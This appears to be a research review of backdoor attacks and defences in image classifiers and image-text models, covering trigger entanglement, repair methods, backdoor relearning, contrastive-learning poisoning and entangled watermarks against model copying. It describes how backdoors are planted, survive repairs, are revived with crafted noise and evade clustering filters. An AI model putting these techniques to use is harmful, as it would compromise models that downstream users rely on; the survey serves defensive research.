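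A high poisoning rate doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will work either. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks poisoned at 10%, using more clean data than Min and colleagues had. The BadNets patch's success rate fell to 1.5%, but Blend still succeeded 96.1% of the time and SSBA 74.8%. Differences in the networks or fine-tuning settings may explain why the two studies' results conflict, so the poisoning rate is only one of the factors that decide the outcome.

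The interventions change more than entanglement. Extractor tuning discards the old last layer, which linked the backdoor's features to the target class, and trains the extractor much harder than ordinary fine-tuning does. Discarding the last layer can't fully explain the repair, since fine-tuning with a fresh last layer was much less effective. That result supports the view that the features have to move, but it doesn't show that entanglement is the reason. Extractor tuning was also unreliable elsewhere. On traffic signs, it left an average attack success rate of 43.9%, and Blend attacks still had success rates between 82% and 96%.

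A better test would change the amount of entanglement and keep the trigger the same. Blend and Adaptive-Blend come close to this, and Qi and colleagues tested repairs on models backdoored with each. Fine-pruning left attack success rates of 78.1% for Blend and 77.5% for Adaptive-Blend. NAD, which matches attention maps, left rates of 4.9% and 9.5%. Both repairs reduced clean accuracy from nearly 92% to between 77% and 81%. Suppressing separation defeated the clustering defences but made little difference to these two repairs.

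Min and colleagues' own results allow a similar comparison between Blend at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and Adaptive-Blend at 0.3%. After fine-tuning with a fresh last layer, the attacks succeeded 49.8% and 48.7% of the time, respectively. After extractor tuning, the success rates were 6.5% and 10.3%. The gap was wider after a fine-tuning method called NGF, with success rates of 10.0% and 28.5%. Extra entanglement may therefore help a backdoor survive some kinds of fine-tuning, but the effect is much smaller than the one Min and colleagues attributed to the poisoning rate.

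### Distance from the backdoored weights

Wei and colleagues' distance-driven repair makes nearly the same change as feature shift tuning, for a different reason. In the version they tested most, it minimizes

−‖w − w₀‖ + λ max(0, L − ε),

where w again stands for the weights of the network's linear layers, and their overall length is fixed. The first term rewards distance from the backdoored weights. The second penalizes the error on clean images only when it exceeds a limit ε. They set ε to 0.1, which corresponds to about 90% confidence in the correct class.

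When w and w₀ have the same length,

‖w − w₀‖² = 2‖w₀‖² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩.

Increasing the distance is therefore the same as reducing the inner product. For a network with a single linear layer, both methods push the last layer in the same direction and rely on the clean error to keep the network useful. But Wei and colleagues don't mention entanglement in their explanation. They say ordinary fine-tuning fails because it stops in a region of weights where the backdoor still works, and a larger move gets out of that region. The success of feature shift tuning fits this explanation and Min and colleagues' equally well, so it can't show which is right.

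In the networks poisoned at 10%, where fine-tuning had left Blend's success rate at 96.1%, the distance-driven method reduced it to 0.2%, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the method left the success rates of all three attacks tested below 1.3%. These backdoors were no harder to remove than those planted at 10%, which suggests that entanglement at low rates is not a serious obstacle to repair.

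Wei and colleagues also tried backdoors trained to sit in a wide, flat region of low error, where small changes to the weights have little effect on them. In the flattest case, BadNets succeeded 71.2% of the time after fine-tuning, 54.8% after FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that reduces unusually large weights, and 1.2% after the distance-driven repair. For Blend, the three figures were 82.2%, 91.9% and 2.7%. Flatness hindered ordinary fine-tuning more than anything in these studies that can be traced to overlapping representations, but a repair that moved the weights far enough still worked.

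### Planting a backdoor with limited data

Entanglement can also make a backdoor harder to plant. In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) considered a victim who gathers training data from several sources, one of which the attacker controls. The attacker may have only a few images, images of only one class, or images in a different style from the rest. On CIFAR-10, attacks became less successful as each of these limits tightened.

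Li and colleagues use "entanglement" to mean that a network relies on both the trigger and the ordinary content of an image when it classifies poisoned inputs. Their definition does not concern where representations lie. Suppose the attacker can poison only pictures of cars. The network may learn that a car with the trigger belongs to the target class, and then respond weakly to a dog with the trigger because the car content is missing. If the attacker has only correctly labeled images of the target class, the ordinary content is already enough to predict the label, so training does little to make the network learn the trigger.

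With 1,000 poisoned images in each case, attacks using all classes worked best, those using one other class came second, and those using only the target class came last, as this account predicts. Li and colleagues also found that limited data weakened Blend more than the BadNets patch, which they attribute to Blend's trigger being an ordinary picture and so more like the images it is mixed into. Heat maps of the regions that influenced a backdoored network also differed between images with the same trigger. Both are indirect evidence, because a patch may be easier to learn from few examples, and a heat map that varies from image to image doesn't show which features the network combined.

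Their intervention is more convincing. Before poisoning the images, they added faint noise chosen so that a general image model could no longer classify them correctly. With less ordinary content to learn from, the network should rely more on the trigger. When the attacker had images of only the target class, the noise raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 by 187% for the BadNets patch and 150% for Blend, relative to the same attacks without it. The victim model's accuracy on clean images did not fall.

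An attacker with little data therefore faces a trade-off. Tying the trigger to ordinary features weakens the backdoor on images that lack those features, just as regularization samples weakened the backdoor in Adaptive-Blend. But this tie may also be why Zhang and colleagues' label-specific backdoors, which respond to the trigger only on one class of image, were hard to remove.

### How quickly a removed backdoor returns

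A repaired network that no longer responds to the trigger may still retain some of the backdoor in its weights. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a later study by largely the same team that developed feature shift tuning, tested this by training repaired networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after this retraining, for backdoors originally planted at a poisoning rate of 5%.

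| Network | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| ANP (pruning) | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Path-aware minimization | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

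The Blend backdoor came back in repaired networks after training on a single poisoned image. Networks that had never had a backdoor barely learned it from the same training, so the repaired ones must have kept something that made relearning easy. Three other repairs, including FT-SAM, did no better than feature shift tuning in most cases. The test depends on using very few poisoned images. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets because ten would have taught the backdoor to a clean network as well.

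Entanglement at low poisoning rates doesn't explain why the backdoors return. The team repeated the test with backdoors planted at a 10% poisoning rate, where their earlier study had found that triggered and clean images were well separated and repair was easy. After feature shift tuning and retraining, those backdoors also came back, with success rates between 74% and 100%.

Exact purification, which fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled images that contain the real trigger, held up well. A defender normally can't do this, but the result shows that a lasting repair exists for these four attacks.

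To find out what was different about exact purification, Min and colleagues followed the straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the repaired weights W₁, testing the network at

(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

With the ordinary repairs, the backdoor worked more than 20% of the time once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored weights. With exact purification, it worked about 2% of the time or less until backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. In that sense, the ordinary repairs had stopped too close to the backdoored weights. Feature shift tuning was one of these repairs, even though it is designed to push the last layer away from its old weights, so distance in the last layer alone doesn't prevent relearning. The study didn't include Wei and colleagues' method, which in most tests also measured distance only in the linear layers.

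Path-aware minimization, the team's new repair method, tries to keep the backdoor from returning when the weights move back towards their backdoored values. At each training step, it moves a copy of the current weights a short way towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the current weights. This trains the network to classify correctly even after such a move. The training data are clean images and correctly labelled images containing a trigger estimated by trigger inversion.

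On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after retraining. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The method was less secure on TinyImageNet, where SSBA's success rate rose back to 14.3%. It also needs a reasonable estimate of the trigger. The results use different step sizes for different attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't match the step size to it. Min and colleagues recommend raising the step size until clean accuracy reaches a set minimum.

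Relearning requires someone to train the repaired network on poisoned data, which could happen if a customer fine-tunes it on images from an untrusted source. Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired network. They trained a small second network to add faint noise to each image so that the repaired network's outputs matched those of a retrained copy. Adding this noise to triggered images raised the attack success rate by an average of 66 percentage points across five repairs. The noise had little effect on clean images or on networks that had never had a backdoor, so it probably reactivated remains of the original backdoor. An attacker needs a copy of a repaired network to prepare the noise, but the attack still worked 32% of the time on average when the defender had used a different repair from the one in that copy.

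## Backdoors in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a latent representation, without labels. A customer then adds a small classifier and trains it on labelled images for a particular task. Many customers may build on the same encoder, so one backdoor can spread to many products. But the attacker has no labels to change, which limits how they can link a trigger to a class.

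### Planting a trigger without labels

The training method makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The encoder learns to give the two copies, x and x⁺, similar representations, and to give copies of other images different ones. In SimCLR, a standard version of the method, the loss for x is

−log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, x⁻)/τ) ) ].

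Here s is the similarity of two representations, the sum runs over copies x⁻ of other images, and τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is small when x is much more similar to x⁺ than to any x⁻. MoCo, another version, uses a loss of the same form, while BYOL uses only the matching pairs.

No term in this loss depends on a class. The encoder places pictures of frogs near one another because they share features that survive cropping and recolouring. In supervised learning, an attacker can put a trigger on a picture of a dog and label it "frog". In contrastive learning, the same picture would link the trigger to dogs, so the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of frogs instead. Both copies of each picture contain the trigger and the frog, so the encoder learns to represent the two together. Adding the trigger to a picture of a dog can then move its representation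 towards those of frogs.

The trigger also has to survive the cropping and recolouring. The CTRL attack does this by strengthening certain frequencies across the whole image instead of adding a patch. According to *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), a newer attack, Noisy Alignment, uses the random crops to strengthen the link between the trigger and the target.

### Supervised and contrastive poison compared

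*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised and contrastive training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. (This is a different team from the one that studied attackers with limited data.) They poisoned 1% of the training data. In the main comparisons, they put the trigger only on images of the target class, and the supervised versions kept the correct labels. CTRL's frequency trigger succeeded 61.5% to 98.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the contrastive method, and 42% to 48% on ImageNet100.

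The error on poisoned images fell much faster than the error on clean ones in supervised training, but at a similar pace in contrastive training. In two-dimensional plots, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster under supervised training but overlapped with clean images of the target class under contrastive training.

The supervised result shows that correct labels don't guarantee overlap, although they seemed to help protect the Grond backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that a supervised network can predict the label from a sufficiently obvious trigger alone, so it learns little else from the poisoned images.

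### The entanglement ratio

To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues took clean test images of the target class and looked at which images had the most similar representations. They treated the poisoned images as a class of their own. For a class c, the entanglement ratio is

ER(c) = (1/mk) Σ n_c(x),

where m is the number of test images, k is the number of nearest neighbours examined for each, and n_c(x) is how many of x's neighbours belong to class c. Suppose there are three test images, each with ten neighbours, of which four, three and two are poisoned. The ratio for the poison is then 9/30, or 30%. If neighbours were random and all groups were the same size, it would be about 9% with ten ordinary classes and 1% with a hundred.

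In supervised attacks, the ratio for the poison was about the same as for any wrong class. In contrastive attacks, it was much higher. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, it was about 31%, roughly equal to the ratio for the target class, so a clean target image had about as many poisoned neighbours as clean neighbours from its own class.

That figure probably comes from an extreme case. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, 500 in each class, so poisoning 1% of the data with images from one class would use up the whole class. The encoder would then have seen the target's features only alongside the trigger. The same is true of ImageNet100. The stated sample sizes, 800 images per class and 1,000 test images, also exceed the 600 images in a CIFAR-100 class, so the measurement must have reused images or used smaller samples. CIFAR-10 is a fairer test because only a tenth of the target class was poisoned,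 and its contrastive ratios were still well above those for the wrong classes.

The overlap extended beyond the last layer. The ratios showed a similar pattern when Li and colleagues cut the encoder short at various depths. Accuracy on the ordinary task and the backdoor's success rate also rose together through the layers. A classifier attached at an early layer had 64.5% accuracy and a 15.2% attack success rate, compared with 83.1% and 86.4% for one attached at the end.

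### Why a stronger trigger can fail

As the trigger becomes more prominent, the success rate of a supervised attack rises to nearly 100% and stays there, while that of a contrastive attack rises and then drops sharply. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, for square trigger patches of different widths.

| Patch width | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
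| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

With a very small patch, the encoder matches the two copies of a poisoned image by their ordinary content and learns little about the trigger. The attack's success rate of about 10% is what we would expect from a harmless patch if a tenth of the test images belonged to the target class. With a very large patch, the encoder can match the copies by the trigger alone. Poisoned images then resemble one another but no longer resemble the target class, so adding the trigger to an image doesn't make the model assign it to that class. The attack works best with a medium-sized patch, when the encoder represents both the trigger and the ordinary content.

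Two measurements support this explanation. Li and colleagues estimated how much information a triggered image's representation kept about the clean image. In supervised attacks, this information fell quickly to a minimum while the attack kept working. In contrastive attacks, it fell gradually, and the attack was most successful while some of it remained. The entanglement ratio also rose and fell with the attack success rate.

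These attacks therefore require overlap, which an attacker who controls labels does not need. This requirement also makes the attacks fragile. A ten-pixel patch worked best against BYOL and MoCo but was useless against SimCLR, and an attacker who only supplies data may not know which method the victim will use.

### Defences that rely on separation

Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test defences designed for supervised learning. Anti-backdoor learning isolates the training images whose error falls fastest, then trains the model to unlearn them. SCAn looks for a class whose representations fit two groups better than one. Fine-pruning starts by deleting the neurons least active on clean data.

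| Test | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Poison found by anti-backdoor learning, isolating 1% of the data | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| Poison found by SCAn, frequency trigger, 0.5% false positives | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| Poison found by SCAn, patch trigger, 2% false positives | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Neurons deleted to remove the backdoor | about 240 | nearly all |

Anti-backdoor learning found little more of the contrastive poison than the 1% that picking images at random would find. With the patch trigger, SCAn did nearly as well as in supervised learning, but with the frequency trigger it never found more than 28.0% of the poison, even when allowed 2% false positives.

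Pruning lowered attack success and accuracy together, which is good evidence that the contrastive backdoor and the ordinary task used the same neurons. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor resists repair, because Li and colleagues describe only pruning, and in the 2018 tests the fine-tuning after pruning removed backdoors that shared neurons with the task.

Some of the other failures had little to do with contrastive learning. STRIP blends other pictures into an input and flags the input if the prediction hardly varies. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 0.8% of inputs with the patch trigger under contrastive learning. Under supervised learning, it detected 2.4% when the labels were correct and 30.6% when they were false. Neural Cleanse, the trigger inversion method, missed both contrastive backdoors, but it also missed the supervised backdoor with a frequency trigger.

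### A dense cluster inside the target class

Although the poisoned images overlapped with the target class, they were packed together much more tightly than clean images. The average distance within a group, scaled so that the tightest group scores 0, was 0 for triggered images and at least 0.56 for every clean class. Li and colleagues used this difference to filter the training data. They applied DBSCAN, which forms a cluster wherever enough points lie within a set distance of each other, then discarded the densest clusters and retrained the encoder.

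| Poisoning rate | Points needed for a cluster | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

A success rate of 13.3% is close to the 10% expected of a harmless trigger. But the filter has to be nearly perfect. In the last row, it missed only about 55 of the 2,500 poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked more than half the time after retraining. Another algorithm, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poisoned images at a 1% poisoning rate without discarding any clean ones, but it took an hour and a half, compared with ten seconds for DBSCAN.

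The density signal can occur alongside a high entanglement ratio because the ratio is based on the neighbours of clean images. If the poisoned images cluster tightly inside the frog region, a clean frog can have many poisoned neighbours while a poisoned frog has almost no clean ones. The signal probably comes from the trigger the poisoned images share, not from their overlap with the target class. If so, an attacker could weaken it by varying the trigger from image to image, as Qi and colleagues did to scatter their poison. Li and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the filter.

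Poisoned images don't always look densely clustered. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) presents a filter that flags images unusually far from their neighbours. The filter compares each image with a small random sample of the data. That sample would contain few other poisoned images, so a poisoned image might look isolated even if it belongs to a tight cluster.

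Li and colleagues also tried CLP, the defence that prunes unusually sensitive channels using only the weights. It reduced the attack success rate to 14.3% and left accuracy at 80.4%. The backdoor evidently used some unusually sensitive channels even though its neurons were active on clean images. CLP prunes a channel when its sensitivity is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average. Values of u from 1.8 to 6.5 worked for the supervised backdoor, but only values from 2.2 to 3.0 worked for the contrastive one. The team chose 2.4 by finding where clean accuracy began to level off, which doesn't require the trigger. When they applied CLP after the poorly tuned filter, the success rate fell from 43.8% to 12.6%.

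### Image-text models and InverTune

CLIP, the best-known image-text model, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar representations. The loss is contrastive, but the caption can serve as a label. An attacker can put a trigger on any picture and caption it "mushroom", even if it contains no mushroom. So once again, the poisoned pictures don't need to overlap with real pictures of mushrooms.

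*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) repairs such models without being given the trigger or the target class. It first searches for a single change to the images that makes the model misclassify as many of them as possible, and takes the class that gains the most predictions as the target. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class and finds the neurons that respond most to it. Finally, it trains only those neurons to respond to the trigger as they do to clean images, while an extra loss term keeps the model's image-text similarities close to their old values.

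Across the six attacks tested (BadNets, Blend, SIG, WaNet, BadEncoder and BadCLIP), the repair reduced attack success by an average of 89.88 percentage points on ImageNet and 97.58 in a test of matching images to captions. No attack succeeded more than 1.8% of the time afterwards. The paper's summary gives the average reduction as 97.87%, but that number matches the result for BadCLIP alone on ImageNet, where its success rate fell from 98.36% to 0.49%.

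But these backdoors were mostly not entangled with the target class's images. Sun and colleagues measured three of them, BadNets, SIG and BadCLIP, in two kinds of network. At most 0.1% of triggered images lay nearest to the target class, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The triggered images formed their own cluster and matched the target only through its text.

*BadCLIP++* reports results that support this for BadNets but complicate it for BadCLIP. When the researchers replaced the text with a new classifier trained on image representations, the success rate of BadNets fell from 97.0% to 0.2%, while that of BadCLIP fell only from 98.8% to 76.0%. BadCLIP's triggered images may be far from the target class but still on its side of the boundary. BadCLIP is therefore the closest to an entangled backdoor among those InverTune is known to have removed.

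A later test showed that InverTune can misidentify an attack's target, a weakness unrelated to entanglement. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, ran InverTune against BadVision, whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, and the attack still succeeded 55.7% of the time in one network and 33.5% in another. In the first network, InverTune had searched with a local patch and selected "maraca" as the target when the correct one was "mushroom". In a similar case with a modified BadCLIP, the attack's success rate after InverTune was 72.6% when InverTune selected the target and 3.5% when the researchers supplied the correct one.

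Wang and colleagues repair the encoder without choosing a target. For each clean image, their method finds a faint change to the whole image and a patch that move its representation as far as possible, then trains the encoder to move the representations of both altered versions back. This cut the success rate of all six attacks they tried to below 1% in both networks. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points in one network and 6.2 in the other. But the method needs very clean data. Adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 used for repair raised BadCLIP's success rate from 0.8% to 19.0%, and adding two raised it to 68.7%.

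Neither study shows what these repairs would do to a backdoor that uses the target class's own features. Retraining the neurons involved might damage the model's recognition of that class. The reported accuracy would hardly reveal this damage because it is an average over 1,000 classes, so losing one class completely would lower it by only 0.1 points.

The attack in *BadCLIP++* would be a better test, because it optimizes the trigger so that triggered images cluster tightly near the centre of the target class's images. It still succeeded at least 96.3% of the time after each of four repairs based on fine-tuning, one of which had cut the original BadCLIP's success rate to 1.6%. The new attack also keeps the weights close to their original values and trains poisoned images and captions to match, so overlap may not be the main reason it survives. The researchers didn't test it against InverTune.

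## Watermarks entangled with the task to survive model copying

In the cases so far, an attacker planted the backdoor and a defender tried to remove it. The owner of a model may also plant a backdoor as a watermark, to prove later that somebody else's model is a copy. Here the thief tries to remove the backdoor, and the owner wants that to be impossible. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) introduces Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), a method meant to make the watermark permanent by forcing it to share representations with the ordinary task.

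### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction is distillation without the owner's consent. The thief sends inputs to the model through its public interface and trains a copy on the answers. An early demonstration by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, worked on commercial services run by BigML and Amazon. If a simple logistic model returns a probability p for an input x, the answer gives the thief a linear equation,

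log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b,

so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all d weights and the constant b. Services that return only the predicted class are harder to copy, but Tramèr and colleagues could still retrain a model from the labels.

A thief can't solve for the weights of a large network this way, so they have to train an imitation. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, needed about 20,000 unlabelled images to copy a CIFAR-10 network to within five percentage points of its accuracy, and about 500,000 to copy an ImageNet network.

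Model extraction is now a dispute between governments as well as companies. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American language models. A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new countermeasures had cut the amount of data harvested from its models by around 90% to 99%. The experiments on entangled watermarks used much smaller models than these, mostly image classifiers.

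A watermark gives the owner evidence that a model was copied, but it doesn't prevent copying. The owner sends triggered inputs to the suspect model and counts how often it outputs the target class. With EWE, Jia and colleagues could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. The count is evidence of copying only if it is higher than an unmarked model would produce. Lukas and colleagues used sets of unmarked networks to estimate this threshold. For EWE, they put it at 5.2% on CIFAR-10 and 16.4% on ImageNet, which an unmarked network should exceed about one time in 20.

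### Why a shared neuron is not enough

Ordinary watermarks tend to disappear when a model is copied because the thief's queries don't contain the trigger. Jia and colleagues used a toy network to show that sharing neurons with the task doesn't solve this. Their watermark used a neuron that the ordinary task also needed, but it still disappeared when the network was copied with ordinary inputs.

A version with one neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose the neuron outputs

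h = max(0, x1 + 3 x2),

and the model predicts the target class when h is above 1. On ordinary inputs, x2 is always 0. The watermark sets it to 1.

| Input | x1 | x2 | h in the original | h in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, target class | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary, another class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another class with watermark | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The task and the watermark both depend on this neuron, so deleting it would destroy both. The thief's copy has a neuron of the same form, max(0, v1 x1 + v2 x2). Training on ordinary queries sets v1 to 1, but x2 is zero in all of these queries, so v2 gets no gradient and keeps its initial value. The table assumes that value is 0, but the copy would lack the watermark for any initial value below 1.

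The shared neuron protects the watermark from pruning but not from copying. A watermark can reach the copy only if it changes some of the answers the thief collects.

A watermark can also be too close to the task's ordinary features. A watermark that worked by raising x1 to 2 would survive copying perfectly, but every honestly trained model would respond to it in the same way, so it could not prove that a model was copied. The owner needs a watermark close enough to the ordinary features that a thief copies it by accident, but unusual enough that honestly trained models don't have it.

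### The soft nearest neighbour loss

In EWE, the model's owner first finds two classes that the network represents similarly, a source class and a target class. The owner adds a trigger to images of the source class and labels them as the target class. Training then alternates between ordinary and watermark batches. On watermark batches, an extra loss term pushes the network to mix its representations of watermarked images with those of ordinary images of the target class.

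That term is the soft nearest neighbour loss, in the form developed by Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*. For b points with representations z_i, each belonging to a group g_i, it is

S = −(1/b) Σ_i log [ Σ_{j≠i, g_j=g_i} exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖z_i − z_k‖²/T) ].

For each point, the numerator adds up the weights of the other points in its group, and the denominator those of all the other points. The fraction is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen neighbour belongs to the point's own group, where nearer points are more likely to be chosen. It is close to 1 when the groups are separate, which makes the loss small, and close to 0 when each point is surrounded by the other group, which makes the loss large.

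The temperature T sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance. Both rows of this table use the same four points on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 4, two of them ordinary and two watermarked. Only the group labels change between rows.

| Ordinary points | Watermarked points | Loss at T = 1 | Loss at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 8.02 | 1.12 |

In the first row, the point at 0 is at distance 1 from its partner. At T = 1, the numerator is e⁻¹ = 0.3679 and the denominator is e⁻¹ + e⁻⁹ + e⁻¹⁶ = 0.3680, so the probability of choosing its partner is 99.97%. In the second row, the point at 0 is at distance 3 from its partner and distance 1 from a watermarked point. The numerator drops to e⁻⁹ and the denominator is unchanged, so the probability falls to 0.03%.

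At T = 100, the distances hardly matter. Each point is about equally likely to choose any of the other three, and only one of those is in its own group, so the loss is close to log 3, or 1.10, for both arrangements. When the temperature is too high, the loss therefore gives the network almost no signal about how to move the points. EWE adjusts the temperature automatically during training.

On watermark batches, the network minimizes

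L − κ Σ_l S_l,

where L is the usual classification error, S_l is the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer l, and κ is the weight of the extra term. Because of the minus sign, mixing the two groups lowers the total. The penalties in the matching attacks, such as the Wasserstein distance, are at their best value when the two sets coincide. This loss can go further. If all four points in the example were in the same place, it would be 1.10, but the interleaved arrangement reaches 8.02, because each point is then nearer to the other group than to its own.

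Mixing groups doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Frosst and colleagues used the same loss to mix the ordinary classes in the hidden layers of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Over 100 runs, accuracy averaged 89.9% with the loss and 89.7% without it. They suggest that the loss encourages features that are useful for several classes. Watermarking requires a less natural kind of mixing, since the network has to represent pictures of one class as if they belonged to another.

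### How much of the watermark reached the copies

Jia and colleagues compared EWE with a baseline watermark trained without the extra loss. On MNIST, copies of the EWE model assigned 65.68% of watermarked inputs to the target class, compared with 0.31% for copies of the baseline model. This is strong evidence that EWE watermarks can survive copying, at least for a simple task.

On CIFAR-10, the watermark succeeded 18.74% of the time in copied networks with EWE and 7.83% with the baseline. The results varied so much between runs that the ranges for the two methods overlap. The EWE watermark was weak even in the original network, where it worked only about a quarter of the time. On CIFAR-100, the baseline succeeded 8.37% of the time before anyone had copied the network, so its low score afterwards shows little about the effect of copying.

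Later tests by other teams gave mixed results. Lukas and colleagues found that EWE's watermark survived on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the copy had the same design as the original, but only on ImageNet when the design was different.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with three ways of copying the network. The thief could train on the full probabilities for each query, on the predicted labels alone, or on the original network's answers to 20 million synthetic images made by a second network. Every watermark in the paper's table worked 100% of the time in the original network. The plain watermark overlays the same content on each marked image.

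| Watermark | Copied from probabilities | Copied from labels | Copied with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.2% | 0.0% | 84.8% |
| EWE | 15.0% | 0.6% | 87.4% |
| T2S | 99.9% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

The EWE watermark survived copying better than the plain watermark when the thief saw the model's probabilities, but it almost disappeared when the thief saw only labels. Entanglement may shift the probabilities slightly on many ordinary images without changing the predicted class. A thief who sees only the class would then collect hardly any trace of the watermark. Mansurov and colleagues found a similar difference in language models, where backdoors passed to student models mainly through the full probabilities.

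The last column shows that survival depends on the queries as well as the watermark. Even the plain, unentangled watermark passed to most of the copies trained with synthetic images, probably because those images vary in ways that ordinary photographs don't. In the one-neuron example, synthetic queries would include inputs where x2 is not zero, and the copy would learn v2 from them.

T2S, the method that Mei and colleagues propose, doesn't try to mix representations. The owner trains a simulated copy alongside the real model and checks whether the watermark works in it. Let θ_T be the weights of the real model, θ_S those of the simulated copy, and L_W the copy's error on watermarked inputs. The copy learns from the real model's answers, so θ_S depends on θ_T, and the chain rule gives

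∂L_W/∂θ_T = (∂L_W/∂θ_S)(∂θ_S/∂θ_T).

The owner uses this gradient to change the real model so that anyone who copies it will also copy the watermark, while continuing to train it on the ordinary task. The rehearsal worked with three kinds of trigger, and when Mei and colleagues left it out, copying largely removed the watermark for all three. The rehearsal's advantage over EWE suggests that overlapping representations only roughly predict what a copy will inherit.

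### Attempts to remove or avoid the watermark

A thief who suspects a watermark can try to remove it by pruning the copy. But to push the watermark's success rate below 20%, Jia and colleagues had to prune so heavily that accuracy fell by more than 40 points. As with Tan and Shokri's matched backdoor, this is good evidence that the task and the watermark used the same neurons.

The watermark also held up against fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, although *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) reports that later methods, including feature shift tuning, can remove it. Fine-pruning removed most of the deliberately shared backdoors in 2018, and the labels used for fine-tuning may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' defender had correctly labelled data. A thief usually has few true labels, which is one reason to copy a model, and fine-tuning on labels from the original model can train the watermark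 back into the copy.

Mei and colleagues have some evidence that also training a copy on true labels lowers T2S's success rate. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 73.9% for a smaller network trained on both the marked model's probabilities and the true labels, compared with 99.9% for copies trained on the probabilities alone. The network's smaller size may account for part of that gap.

Neural Cleanse has a different difficulty, because it needs a change that works on images of every class. In EWE, the model's owner puts the trigger only on images of the source class, so the network isn't trained to respond to it on other images, and a change that works on every class may not exist.

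Instead of repairing the copy, a thief could try to recognize the owner's test queries and refuse to answer them. The soft nearest neighbour loss might help the thief, because Frosst and colleagues found that networks trained with it to mix their ordinary classes set unfamiliar inputs apart more clearly. After training on photographs of house numbers, such a network put CIFAR-10 pictures in a cluster of their own, while a standard network confidently classified them as digits. A detector can look for unfamiliar inputs because they have unusually few neighbours from their predicted class. However, EWE trains watermarked images to have ordinary images of the target class as neighbours, which should hide them from this check if the mixing carries over to the copy.

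### The price of forced sharing

The watermark lowered accuracy by an average of 0.81 percentage points. Most of this came from a residual network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), which lost about 3.3 points. The other losses averaged about 0.3 points.

Jia and colleagues found residual networks harder to entangle in general, and the way these networks compute suggests why. Each block adds its result to its own input:

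z_{l+1} = z_l + F_l(z_l).

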